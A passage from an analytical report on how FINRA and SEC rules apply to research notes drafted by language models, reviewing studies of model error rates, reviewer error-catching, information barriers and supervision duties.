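Small investment banks are exempt from several of these rules, including the ban on bankers reviewing drafts. To qualify, a firm must have averaged, over three years, no more than 10 banking deals a year and $5m a year in revenue from them. It must still protect its analysts from pressure.

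### What a shared model can carry into research

Banks have traditionally used separate offices, separate files and rules about who may talk to whom to keep confidential deals from analysts. A shared language model can unintentionally undo this separation.

Many firms let a model search their internal documents. The software splits the documents into short passages and indexes them. When an employee asks a question, it adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. If the index contains both banking and research files, and the software doesn't check what the employee may see, an analyst's question about the manufacturer can bring up a banker's memo. An AI agent can cause the same problem if it runs under an account with broader access than the analyst's.

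Training a model on banking documents is harder to undo than giving it access to them, because the firm can lock a folder of documents but can't easily block off what the model learned from them.

Suppose the manufacturer has hired the bank to prepare a share sale, and its confidential budget forecasts a margin of 14.2% for next year. If the model finds the budget and puts that figure in the draft, an analyst reading the note can't tell whether the figure was leaked or hallucinated. Trying to trace it to the public filing would catch either problem. It wouldn't catch a model that wrote more favorably about the company because it had read the budget, so keeping the file away from the model is safer than inspecting its output.

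Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires broker-dealers to have and enforce written procedures reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, which is important information the market doesn't have. An SEC complaint, summarised in FindKnowDo's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer for Failing to Protect Customers' Trading Information*, suggests how the regulator might approach a shared index. The SEC alleged that nearly all of a firm's employees, including those trading for the firm itself, had access to customers' trade details and could have used them to trade ahead of customers, although the firm had advertised information barriers. These are allegations, and the case didn't involve language models, but the section 15(g) charge was based on weak barriers and didn't depend only on proof of a profitable trade.

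Information can also leak out of research. In 2010 the SEC applied section 15(g) to information about a firm's own research, in a case against the Buckingham Research Group that FINRA cites in its guidance. If a trader asks the firm's chatbot about the manufacturer and it returns an unpublished price target of $68.16, the trader has information that clients don't.

Under the same guidance, the rules for bond research don't strictly require physical separation between analysts and traders, but FINRA expects it unless a small firm can't reasonably afford it. Physical separation achieves little if both departments search the same index. The nearest software equivalent is a separate index for research, or at least a permission check before the search runs. FINRA also suggests that firms consider how to monitor which systems AI agents access and how the agents handle data.

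If a banker's memo reaches the analyst, she will still know what she read after deleting the passage from her draft. Compliance staff would normally have to consider stopping her from publishing on the company until the information is public or out of date.

### Research bought from someone else

FINRA's definition of third-party research is easier for an AI vendor to meet than the exemption in Regulation AC, which depends on a human analyst. Rule 2241 requires only that a "person other than the member" produced the report. A company can legally be a person, so a vendor whose AI agents write every word could qualify.

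A firm has lighter duties for third-party research. It can't distribute research that it knows, or has reason to know, isn't objective or reliable, and it must label the report clearly as someone else's. But it only has to check for false statements that it should notice from reading the report or that it already knows about from other information. If the research also counts as independent, the firm doesn't have to do this review.

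| | The firm's own report | Third-party report | Independent third-party report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the content | The firm | An outsider, possibly with the firm's input | An outsider, with no input from the firm |
| What the firm's procedures must address | Reliable facts and a reasonable basis for ratings | False statements that are apparent on reading or that the firm already knows about | No review for false statements |
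| Would they catch the 14.2% margin? | They should | Only if the firm already has the right figure | Probably not |

The manufacturer note shows how much the middle column leaves out, since nobody would find the wrong margin just by reading the note. If the broker-dealer had its own analyst covering the company, with 11.4% in her spreadsheet, the firm would arguably already have the information that exposed the error. A broker-dealer that didn't cover the company wouldn't have that information, and this provision wouldn't require it to look.

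Research is independent only if the vendor decides the content without any input from the broker-dealer and has no relationship with the broker-dealer that is reasonably likely to inform the content. An ordinary subscription to finished reports could meet this test, but a report that the vendor's system generates from the broker-dealer's prompt would not, because the prompt is input. If the broker-dealer's own staff operate a rented model, the model is only a tool, as under Regulation AC, so the broker-dealer owes the full duties.

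The ban on distributing research that a firm has reason to know is unreliable creates an awkward incentive not to test a vendor's model. If a firm tests the model and finds frequent errors, it clearly has reason to know the research is unreliable, and it can avoid learning this by not testing. The "reason to know" standard should stop firms from ignoring obvious warnings, but it doesn't clearly require them to test.

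### Proposals to change the rules

As of 12 October 2026, FINRA had no filing pending before the SEC to amend Rule 2241 or Rule 2242, and its list of rule changes approved or put into effect over the previous 12 months included no amendments to either rule. Its policy agenda includes a project to streamline the research rules "consistent with applicable statutes". FINRA held a roundtable on research in January 2026 and was still gathering views in October. It also has a separate project to produce guidance on how its rules apply to AI tools, which was at about the same stage after a roundtable in September.

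Cook has called the research rules effective but "not immutable". In *Form Meets Function* (2025), SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, has already asked for a standard conflict warning in place of several specific disclosures, an end to the disclosure about analysts' pay from banking revenue, and more freedom over layout. These changes would simplify conflict disclosures, which software could often fill in anyway. They wouldn't change the duties to use reliable facts and give reasonable ratings, or clarify whether a prompt designer is an analyst.

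FINRA has also proposed loosening its rules on approving communications with the public. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the proposal would still require a principal (a registered supervisor) to approve research for retail investors before the firm uses it.

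## How accurate is model-drafted analysis, and do reviewers catch its errors?

FINRA expects firms to have reasonable procedures for ensuring their research is accurate. How much checking this requires depends on how often models make mistakes and how often reviewers catch them. Models now get most individual facts right when given the filings, but a research note contains dozens of facts, so even a low error rate leaves many notes with at least one error.

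### Errors in notes written from filings

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies over 12 quarters. For each memo, the system received the company's filing, earnings release and related documents for that quarter and could use only those. The memos had to be 900 to 1,200 words long, with no rating or target price. The researchers split the memos into 77,272 claims and used software to compare each claim with the same documents.

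The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the system, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

Wrong figures made up 61% to 88% of each system's errors, and miscalculated growth rates made up another 6% to 25%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed information that it had in fact disclosed. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found swapped rows from a table of company guidance and operating cash flow confused with free cash flow.

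In a memo on Home Depot, Codex wrote in three places that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. The memo also put building-materials sales at $52.8bn in a quarter when the whole company sold $39.7bn, evidently because Codex had used a full-year figure. A careful reader could spot the second mistake without opening the filing, but would have to check the filing to spot the first.

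When people rechecked 200 of the contradicted claims, they agreed with the software on 188. The true error rate could still be higher, because the software couldn't settle another 5% to 11% of claims and may have missed errors in those it marked "verified." The paper leaves blanks where the results of a similar check on the verified claims should be. On the other hand, the models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the best ones now available.

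They also had an easier job than many research departments would give them, because someone had already picked the right documents. Agents that find their own sources seem to do worse. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study from JPMorganChase's AI research group, tested four agents from 2025 that search the web and write long reports. Between 11% and 34% of the agents' claims did not appear in the source they cited. Another 3% to 13% had links that were too generic, changeable or inaccessible to check. Language models did the checking, and some of these claims may still be true, but a reviewer can't assume that a cited source supports the claim.

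Models also invent sources. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on academic references and found that between 14% and 95% of each model's references were invalid.

### Harder analytical work

Models are better at summarising a filing than at valuing a company. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests models on 450 private questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The models could use a calculator and search SEC filings and the web. An answer scored zero if it got an essential fact or number wrong.

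By late October 2026 the best model scored 65.4% overall. The leading score was 84.8% for analysing earnings and 74.5% for analysing disclosures, but only 52.0% for comparing companies' valuations and 34.5% for building financial models. Accuracy also falls when a model has to combine documents. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), which tested 17 models on SEC filings, accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions about one company over several years than on questions about a single document.

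These scores have risen quickly. When *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025) introduced the original test, the best models struggled to score above 50% on easier questions. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 69.5% on a newer version, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the newer version has different graders and revised questions.

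One wrong number can lose a model all the marks for a question, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 35% of its figures are wrong. The score also doesn't show that a junior analyst would do better. It suggests that a firm should check a valuation much more carefully than a summary of an earnings call. In the manufacturer note, the margin is a simple lookup, which models usually get right, while the choice of 12 times operating income is closer to the work they do worst.

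### Models against human analysts

Haque and colleagues also compared their agents with professionals. They collected 100 reports on 25 large companies from two research firms and had the agents write matching ones. With GPT-5 as the grader, one firm's analysts scored 2.84 out of 4 for quality and the best agent scored 2.31. The other firm's results showed the same overall pattern. In a small trial, GPT-5's judgments had matched those of human experts on 80% of comparisons.

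The forecasts and stock picks were more mixed:

| | The firm's analysts | Best agent on each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, revenue | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Forecast error, operating income | 5.3% | 16.8% |
| Forecast error, earnings per share | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| Forecast error, free cash flow | 51.9% | 9.5% |
| Share price had reached the target after six months | 40.0% | 57.1% |
| Buy or sell call was right after six months | 53.3% | 76.9% |

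The right-hand column overstates how well any one agent did, because it shows the best result in each row and different agents produced those results. A more serious problem is that the researchers generated the AI reports after the professionals had published theirs, and in some cases after the company had announced its results. They told the agents to use only earlier information, and nearly all the citations complied, but an agent could have read a later article without citing it. I would give little weight to the agents' better stock picks. Their worse revenue and operating income forecasts are more convincing, since any leaked information should have improved those forecasts.

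A separate comparison also favoured people, though not by much: *FinResearchBench* (2025) scored expert-written reports at 81.4 and the best agent's at 76.6.

A model's opinion may also be less independent than it looks. *Fin-Bias* (2026) examined the ratings that models produced from analysts' reports. These mostly matched the analyst's rating even when the researchers had removed it from the report, and agreement was higher when it was left in. A firm that feeds other brokers' research into its model may therefore get a restatement of the consensus.

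### When the model has already read the answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model trained in 2026 to forecast the manufacturer's earnings for 2024. The model's training text may include news stories about those earnings, in which case it can repeat the reported figures instead of forecasting them. This problem, which researchers call look-ahead bias, makes the model look like a better forecaster than it is.

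*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) splits lookahead bias into two quantities, each between 0 and 1: how much of a particular company's result the model absorbed in training, and how much the model tends to use such memories when it forecasts. Memory distorts a forecast only if both are above zero, so the method tests for each separately.

The cleanest safeguard is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. That leaves a short period to study, and the researcher must still keep later articles out of the model's searches. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes hiding company names and dates from the model instead. This helps, but a distinctive set of figures could still identify a company.

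According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), an earlier study, FINSABER, found that much of the extra return from model-driven trading disappeared once researchers controlled for look-ahead bias and for survivorship bias, which comes from leaving out companies that failed. A broker-dealer that cites a model's past forecasts to support the model's target prices should be able to show that the model hadn't already seen the outcomes.

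### What happened when analysts got AI tools

Xue and colleagues' study of FactSet's AI launch also measured the quality of analysts' work, using 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it discussed. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and were more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, by about 0.16 standard deviations, and the reports generated less trading.

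Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. A statistical model that used the same kinds of information showed no similar decline. The researchers concluded that the information was still good but that busy analysts had more of it than they could process.

Analysts chose whether to use FactSet, and the data end in October 2024, so the study is weak evidence about today's tools. It also cites other research in which AI tools improved forecasts. But the pattern matters for review because a firm that adopts AI to publish more per analyst creates the conditions in which accuracy fell.

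### Do reviewers notice the errors?

People who check AI output check some parts more closely than others. Luo and colleagues cite a field study of accounting by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, which found that professionals concentrated on the parts where the AI signalled low confidence. A finished research note usually contains no such signal, so the incorrect 14.2% margin looks the same as a correct one.

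In a newsroom study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists used an AI tool to help turn articles into short videos. An editor found 15 major errors in the videos and traced 11 to the AI; the journalists had accepted those 11 and filmed them. The researchers suspected that people on a deadline were skimming. The study counted only the errors that got through, so it can't show what share the journalists caught.

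Telling reviewers what to look for can help, though perhaps not with numbers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged AI answers to scholarly questions. One expert noticed made-up citation details without prompting, and eight did when given a list of possible errors. One expert noticed invented numbers without the list, and none did with it. The answers may have contained few invented numbers, but reviewers with a checklist still need to open the source.

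*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before they accepted an AI's plan and draft. People given the "assumptions" prompt accepted the fewest flawed drafts and those given the "what if" prompt accepted the most, but the difference was fairly small.

How many errors reviewers catch can depend on how many they expect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When they knew the true rate, no errors reached the client. When the experimenters told them it was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong, which was three-quarters of the flawed ones. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the numbers may not carry over to people. But the study still helps explain how errors get through, because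 every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it.

A firm might instead ask a second model to review the first one's draft. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could waste much of a human reviewer's time.

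Software does far better when the question is narrower. In Vals AI's ClaimBench, a system receives a claim and an excerpt from an annual filing and must decide whether the excerpt supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. Language models scored between 99.2% and 100%. But ClaimBench supplies the relevant excerpt, and finding it is part of the difficulty. Luo and colleagues' software, for example, sometimes checked a quarterly figure against full-year evidence.

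### An illustration: how many errors get published?

Suppose a research department publishes 1,000 model-drafted notes a year, each containing 50 factual claims, and 1.3% of the claims are wrong, close to the rate Luo and colleagues measured. The drafts would contain 650 errors. If reviewers catch a share *c* of them and errors occur independently, the chance that a published note contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − 0.013 × (1 − *c*))^50.

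| Share of errors caught | Errors published | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | 480 |
| 30% | 455 | 367 |
| 70% | 195 | 177 |
| 90% | 65 | 63 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real firm. The 30% and 70% rows roughly match the worst and best systems in Litvak's test, which used a different kind of document. Real errors also cluster. At Codex's error rate and number of claims, the formula predicts errors in about 68% of its memos, but only 37% had any, because a few memos contained many.

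All errors count equally in the table, though most wouldn't change a rating. The manufacturer's margin is one of fifty claims, but both the target price and the rating depend on it.

### What a reasonable review would involve

FINRA has not set an acceptable error rate, and these studies cannot determine what "reasonable" requires in a particular case. But they make it hard to defend a review in which an analyst only checks that the draft makes sense and no person or program compares its figures with the filing.

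Cost is not a good reason to skip that comparison. On ClaimBench, one specialised system scored 99.7% at $0.10 per 1,000 claims, so checking a 50-claim note would cost half a cent, plus the cost of finding the right passages. An analyst could then spend her time on the numbers that drive the rating, the valuation method and anything the draft left out, since every system in Litvak's test failed on omissions. She also needs to see how the model reached its answer. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) grades the steps as well as the result, on the grounds that an answer's value depends on whether another analyst can audit it.

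Human checking is much more expensive than drafting with a model. GPT-5.5 wrote a memo for about $1.50 in Luo and colleagues' study, while half an hour of an analyst's time costs about $275 at the SEC's rate. This gives firms an obvious incentive to cut review time. A firm that does should at least know how often its reviewers miss errors. Telling reviewers that the model is nearly always right may make them miss more.

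Working securities analysts are the group with the least evidence. Tests of journalists, academics and language models are a rough guide to how often an analyst with a filing open and a deadline approaching would miss the 14.2%. A firm could measure how often its own reviewers miss errors by planting some in drafts and counting how many they catch, although *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate the detection rate.

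## How must a firm supervise and approve model-drafted research?

FINRA expects every broker-dealer to check research drafts and also requires it to supervise the people who produce them. When a model writes the first draft, the firm must work out whether its supervisors should monitor the analyst, the model or the finished report.

### Supervisors and written procedures

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm to run a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with the securities laws and FINRA's rules. The firm must write down its procedures, enforce them, name its supervisors and state each one's responsibilities. Every registered person, including a research analyst, needs an assigned supervisor. The firm must review its businesses at least once a year, and it keeps final responsibility for supervision even when it assigns tasks to its staff.

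Rule 3110 still applies to a firm that fully automates its research notes. Much of the rule concerns the activities of associated persons, and a model is not an associated person. But the firm's written procedures must also cover the types of business it engages in, which include publishing research regardless of whether an employee or a model drafts the text.

A firm must promptly amend its procedures when its supervisory system changes. Procedures that describe an analyst building a valuation and a supervisor reading it go out of date once a model does the drafting. For the manufacturer note, revised procedures might list which models analysts may use for which tasks and state who may override a failed check. They might also require a link from each figure to a page of the filing and require the analyst to confirm the numbers behind the target price. Rule 3110 doesn't prescribe any of these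 steps, so the firm chooses its own and must be able to defend them as reasonable for its business.

Supervisors generally can't supervise their own work, though very small firms have some leeway. An analyst who prompts a model and corrects its draft is doing her own work, so somebody else still has to supervise her. A firm could easily overlook this, because checking a model's draft feels like reviewing a subordinate's work.

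Rule 3110's most specific requirements for evidence of review apply to letters, emails and internal messages. The record must identify the reviewer, the item, the date and any action the firm took over a significant problem, and "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". That standard doesn't apply directly to published research, but FINRA is unlikely to accept less for a report that clients may trade on. A publishing log that shows a supervisor approved forty drafts in twenty minutes is evidence against the firm.

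### When the mistake is the model's

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC censure, restrict or suspend a broker-dealer, or revoke its registration, if the firm "failed reasonably to supervise" someone who broke the federal securities laws while under its supervision. Section 15(b)(6) lets the SEC sanction an individual supervisor for the same failure.

The charge requires a violation by "another person", and the Act defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body. A model is none of these, so if it hallucinates a margin, the SEC would still have to find a human or a company that broke the law, however bad the firm's supervision was.

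The analyst in the manufacturer example may not have committed a violation that section 15(b)(4)(E) covers, because she believed the note and certified it truthfully. If she was careless, she may have broken only FINRA's research rules, which fall outside the section. It covers violations of the federal statutes it lists, the rules under them, and the rules of the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board. If she published a figure she had strong reason to think the model had invented, that could be fraud, which the section does cover.

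The company that supplied the model is less likely to qualify as the person the firm failed to supervise. A company can be a person under the Act, but a broker-dealer doesn't ordinarily supervise its software suppliers, and selling a model that makes mistakes is not in itself a securities violation. An engineer who configured the model works under the firm's supervision, but the SEC would still have to show that he broke the law. The federal charge therefore gets harder to bring as the firm hands more of the work to software, because fewer people could have committed the violation it requires.

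Rule 3110 fills much of this gap. In reviewing disciplinary cases, the SEC has held that a firm can break the rule even if nobody under its supervision broke any other. FINRA could therefore charge a firm that published a model's numbers unchecked with having an unreasonable supervisory system, without first showing that a person broke another rule. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, so this is a serious alternative to the federal charge.

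Section 15(b)(4)(E) also contains a defence. A firm has not failed to supervise if it had procedures, and a system for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. It must also have carried out its own duties under those procedures without reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring them. The manufacturer note could come out very differently depending on what the firm had done:

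| What happened at the firm | Federal charge for failure to supervise | Charge under Rule 3110 |
|---|---|---|
| It had no procedure for checking a model's figures, and the analyst knowingly published an invented one | Strong, with no defence | Strong |
| It required a check against the filing, but supervisors knew analysts skipped it, and the analyst knowingly published an invented figure | Strong, because the defence probably fails | Strong |
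| It required the check and tested whether analysts did it, but this analyst faked her record | Weak, because the defence probably succeeds | Weak |
| It required the check, and the analyst did it honestly but missed the error | Probably none, for want of a violation | Weak, unless the firm knew such misses were common |
| It had no procedure, and the analyst honestly believed the figure | Probably none, for want of a violation | Strong |

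Using a model makes the most difference in the last row. A human junior who invented the 14.2% could have committed the violation that the federal charge requires. If a model produces the false number and an honest analyst passes it on, only the Rule 3110 charge is likely to remain available, unless the firm itself has committed fraud.

The words "as far as practicable" may also come to require more of firms. Software like the systems Vals AI tested can now do much of the checking of a note's figures against the filing, and a firm that skips such an inexpensive check will struggle to argue that it was impracticable.

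### Models that belong to somebody else

Most firms get their models from vendors. In Regulatory Notice 21-29, published in August 2021, FINRA reminded members that they remain responsible for complying with the rules when they outsource a task. It expects their supervisory systems and written procedures to cover the tasks that vendors perform, and it suggested questions to ask before signing a contract and while the vendor is providing the service. The notice created no new requirements. FINRA issued it before chatbots were widely used, but its reasoning readily applies to them.

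FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) applied the same reasoning to generative AI, including AI features in products the firm already uses. When FactSet added Mercury to its platform, for example, analysts at subscribing firms gained a generative AI tool without a new purchase. A firm whose supervisory system covers only new purchases would have missed it.

A broker-dealer usually can't inspect a rented model's training data or stop the vendor from changing the model. But it can test the model on filings for which it already knows the answers, repeat the test after each update, and require advance notice of updates in the contract. If the vendor won't agree to give notice, the firm can still use the model for tasks where an error would do little harm.

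Some people in the industry think this allocation of responsibility is unfair. In *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, a letter to FINRA, Arroyave describes a "regulatory trap" he saw while running compliance technology at a broker-dealer. Firms depend on outside vendors to capture and archive their messages, but when a vendor's tool fails, only the firm is fined. He wants protection for firms that chose, tested and monitored their vendors in good faith. A general exemption of that kind for research would often leave FINRA with nobody to hold to account for the wrong margin, because most AI vendors aren't FINRA members and FINRA can't discipline them. Good diligence already helps a firm show that its system was reasonable, which gives it some of the protection Arroyave wants.

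### Approval before publication

FINRA's Rule 2210, which covers communications with the public, adds a check on the finished text. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) describes the current requirements and proposes changes to them. A written communication that reaches more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified principal must approve it before the firm uses it, with some exceptions. One that reaches 25 or fewer retail customers in that time is correspondence, and one that goes only to institutional investors is an institutional communication. Firms may write their own review procedures for both and don't have to approve every item in advance.

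If the broker-dealer sends the manufacturer note only to pension funds, Rule 2210 doesn't require anyone to approve it before it goes out, but someone must approve it first if the firm also posts it on a platform for retail customers. Many research departments mainly serve institutions, so a good deal of professional research falls under the more flexible institutional standard.

For research, the approver can be a supervisory analyst instead of a general principal. Supervisory analysts must pass the Series 16 exam and have technical expertise in the kind of product the report covers. They decide whether the firm may publish a report, and can reject one even if the analyst who certified under Regulation AC that the views are her own sincerely holds them.

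He has to apply Rule 2210's content standards, which cover all three kinds of communication. They require communications to be fair and balanced and prohibit false, exaggerated or misleading statements. Unlike Rule 2241, which concerns procedures, Rule 2210 makes no exception on its face for a single wrong figure, and the 14.2% margin is a false statement. The firm could reply that the rule separately prohibits circulating material the firm knows or has reason to know is untrue, and that this prohibition would be redundant if every innocent error already broke the rule. FINRA is more likely to pursue a pattern of errors than a single one, but good procedures may not excuse the wrong figure.

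Rule 2210 sets no minimum review time, and a higher volume of reports could easily shorten reviews. Suppose a supervisory analyst approves the work of 20 analysts, each producing about 144 reports a year, the average implied by the SEC's estimates. That comes to 2,880 reports a year, or 11 to 12 each working day. If he spends 15 minutes on each, approvals take nearly three hours a day. If models help the same 20 analysts publish five times as much, approvals take more than 14 hours a day at that pace. The firm could let him read faster at no initial cost; otherwise, it must hire more approvers or publish less.

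A model's mistakes are harder for the reviewer who approves the report to spot than a tired junior analyst's, which often appear alongside inconsistent tables and unfinished sentences that give the reviewer reason to check further. The firm can show the source of each important figure next to the draft so that the reviewer approves both the evidence and the prose.

### What FINRA and the SEC have told firms about AI

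FINRA has published a good deal of advice on generative AI, but almost none of it is binding. Notices, answers to frequently asked questions and annual reports don't go through the SEC approval that FINRA's rules normally need, so FINRA can discipline a firm for breaking Rule 3110 but not for disregarding Notice 24-09. The advice still matters because an examiner judging whether a firm's supervisory system was reasonable will probably ask what FINRA had already warned about, and a firm can hardly claim that it didn't foresee hallucinations.

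In 2024 FINRA told firms to evaluate generative AI tools before deploying them. It wrote that if a firm uses AI in its supervisory system, for example to screen employees' emails, the firm's procedures "should address" governance of the technology, including model risk, data privacy, reliability and accuracy. In its 2026 oversight report, since succeeded by the 2027 report, FINRA softened the wording, writing that such procedures "may consider" a model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. It didn't explain the change. The difference may mean little, since neither document created a duty, but a compliance officer who wants to argue that FINRA now expects less could cite the 2026 wording.

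The 2026 report also lists measures that firms "may want to consider", including a formal approval process involving both business and technical experts, testing for accuracy, and continuing checks on outputs with a person in the loop. Lawyers tend to use stronger language. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, written for the law firm Covington & Burling, tells members that they "should implement" regular testing and monitoring. That is sensible advice to a client, but it makes one of FINRA's options sound like an obligation.

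FINRA updated its answers to frequently asked questions about advertising regulation in May 2024 to address AI. These answers are closer to law because they explain how a binding rule applies. A firm is responsible for its communications whether a human or a machine wrote them, and the same content standards apply. Chatbot output can be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on who receives it.

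A chatbot makes those categories hard to apply because the firm can't know in advance how many customers will ask the same question. Suppose a retail customer asks whether the manufacturer's shares are cheap, and the chatbot replies with the target price and rating. The reply is correspondence if one customer gets it, but if 26 get essentially the same text within a month, it looks like a retail communication that needed approval before the first customer saw it. A cautious firm would limit the chatbot to passages from research that a principal or supervisory analyst has already approved.

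The SEC has been less specific. Its examinations staff, who inspect firms, publish priorities each year. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, these included whether firms described their AI capabilities accurately and had adequate policies for monitoring or supervising their use of AI. The staff's examples were fraud detection, back-office work, money-laundering controls and trading. Research wasn't among them, but the wording is broad enough to include it. The priorities indicate where inspectors intend to look but impose no duties of their own.

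| Source | What a firm has to do, or may choose to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3110 | Have and enforce a reasonable supervisory system | Binding on FINRA members |
| Section 15(b)(4)(E) | Reasonably supervise people who might break federal securities law | Binding federal statute |
| Rule 2210 | Meet the content standards and approve most retail communications before use | Binding on FINRA members |
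| Advertising answers | Apply Rule 2210 to AI text as to human text | Explain a binding rule |
| Notices 21-29 and 24-09 | Cover vendors and AI tools in supervision | Reminders of existing duties |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Test and monitor AI tools and keep people involved | Options to consider |
| SEC examination priorities | Expect questions about AI policies and claims | Guide to inspections |

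### The proposal to drop mandatory approval

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to stop requiring a principal to approve most retail communications before use. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026) calls the plan one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise how broker-dealers review their communications. Each firm would write its own procedures and decide which categories still needed advance approval. A firm that chose not to review everything in advance would have to train its staff, check afterwards that they followed the procedures, and keep evidence of both. Firms already follow a similar standard for institutional communications.

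FINRA gave AI as one of its main reasons. The current rule requires a firm to know how widely a message will be distributed and whether it makes a recommendation. Both are hard to determine in advance when a system produces messages quickly and in large numbers. Commenters had also told FINRA that mandatory approval by a principal is hard to reconcile with heavy use of AI to review or approve communications.

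The proposal gives firms a non-exhaustive list of eight factors to weigh: the product's complexity and the firm's familiarity with it; the qualifications of those who prepared or endorsed the communication; whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products; whether it promotes the product of an affiliate or other outside party; whether it seems tailored to a particular audience; whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons; how the firm distributes it; and any history of problems with similar communications. The list does not include whether a machine wrote the text, although FINRA adds that firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate an AI tool.

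Research reports for retail investors would keep their special treatment. Proposed Rule 2210(b)(1)(B), in the draft text attached to the notice, would require a firm's procedures to provide for a qualified principal to review each report before first use. A supervisory analyst could still do the review. FINRA would delete the references to supervisory analysts from Rule 2210 only because Rule 1220 already covers their work more fully. A firm that let an AI agent send rated notes to retail customers without a qualified person first reviewing each one would break both the current rule and the proposed one.

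The wording would change slightly, from a direct duty to approve reports to a duty to maintain procedures under which a principal reviews them. A firm might argue that a review needn't end in approval, or that failing to review one report is no longer a violation if its procedures were sound. FINRA describes the new requirement as substantially the same as the old one, which would considerably weaken the first argument. The second is harder to dismiss because the new duty would concern procedures.

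The proposal would have a larger effect on what firms make from a report after it is approved. A model can turn the manufacturer note into a social media post, an email to retail customers and a video script within seconds. Some of these pieces will be too short to count as research reports. If one of them repeats the buy rating, a principal generally has to approve it today before it reaches more than 25 retail customers. Under the proposal, the firm could decide that summaries of approved research are low-risk and review them only after sending them. That may be reasonable for a summary that copies the rating and price target exactly. It is riskier when the model rewrites the argument, because the rewrite can introduce an error that wasn't in the approved note.

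FINRA would also delete the rule that a retail communication containing a recommendation must have a reasonable basis and disclose certain conflicts. Research reports, except for exempt institutional bond research, have their own reasonable-basis duty in Rules 2241 and 2242. A two-sentence, model-written post recommending a stock may not be a research report, and it would lose this express requirement. FINRA would rely instead on the general standards that communications be fair, balanced and not misleading. A recommendation with no basis should fail those standards, but FINRA would have a less direct rule to cite against it.

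### What the filing data show

Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA's advertising department, which checks them against Rule 2210. From 2023 to 2025 the department reviewed 4,501 communications that firms filed before first use and 172,898 that they filed afterwards. It found 24% of the first group and 10% of the second noncompliant, counting technical violations as well as serious ones.

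Most of the gap comes from firms in their first year, which must file communications in advance. They supplied 1,295 of the pre-use filings, of which 889, or 69%, were noncompliant. Among the remaining 3,200 pre-use filings, roughly 190, or about 6%, were noncompliant, which is below the rate for communications filed after use. The gap therefore seems to reflect firms' inexperience with the rules rather than a greater risk in communications filed in advance.

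The figures also bear on approval by a principal, which must happen before the firm files a communication. Principals had therefore approved some 17,000 communications, filed after use, that FINRA's staff found noncompliant. Supporters of the proposal could reasonably conclude that mandatory approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Defenders of mandatory approval could answer that nobody knows how many bad drafts principals stopped, since those never reached FINRA. The data can't settle the argument, and they reveal little about research in particular because about 87% of the post-use filings were for mutual funds and other investment companies.

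### Supervising the message or the model

FINRA accepts that generative AI can be part of a reasonable system for reviewing communications, provided the firm vets, tests and monitors it. One model could therefore draft a customer email and another could check it. A qualified person would still have to review a retail research report, but software could do much of the checking first.

In *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta (2026), a data scientist who works on financial models, makes the boldest case for going further. He argues that reviewing a message makes sense when a person wrote it, but that when a model writes ten thousand, "reviewing any one of them is theater". He proposes that firms supervise the model instead, much as banks already manage the risk of the models they use for other consequential decisions. A team independent of the model's users would test it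 for violations of Rule 2210 before launch, monitor its output for the same violations, and send high-risk messages to a person.

This argument is persuasive for routine messages. A firm learns more from testing its system thoroughly than from having a tired principal glance at message 6,000. The argument is less persuasive for research, because each note makes its own factual claims about a particular company, and validating the model doesn't verify them. The model that wrote the manufacturer note could pass a demanding test and still get this margin wrong. Gupta's own scheme would send performance claims and complex products to a human reviewer, and a note with a rating and a target price should go to one too.

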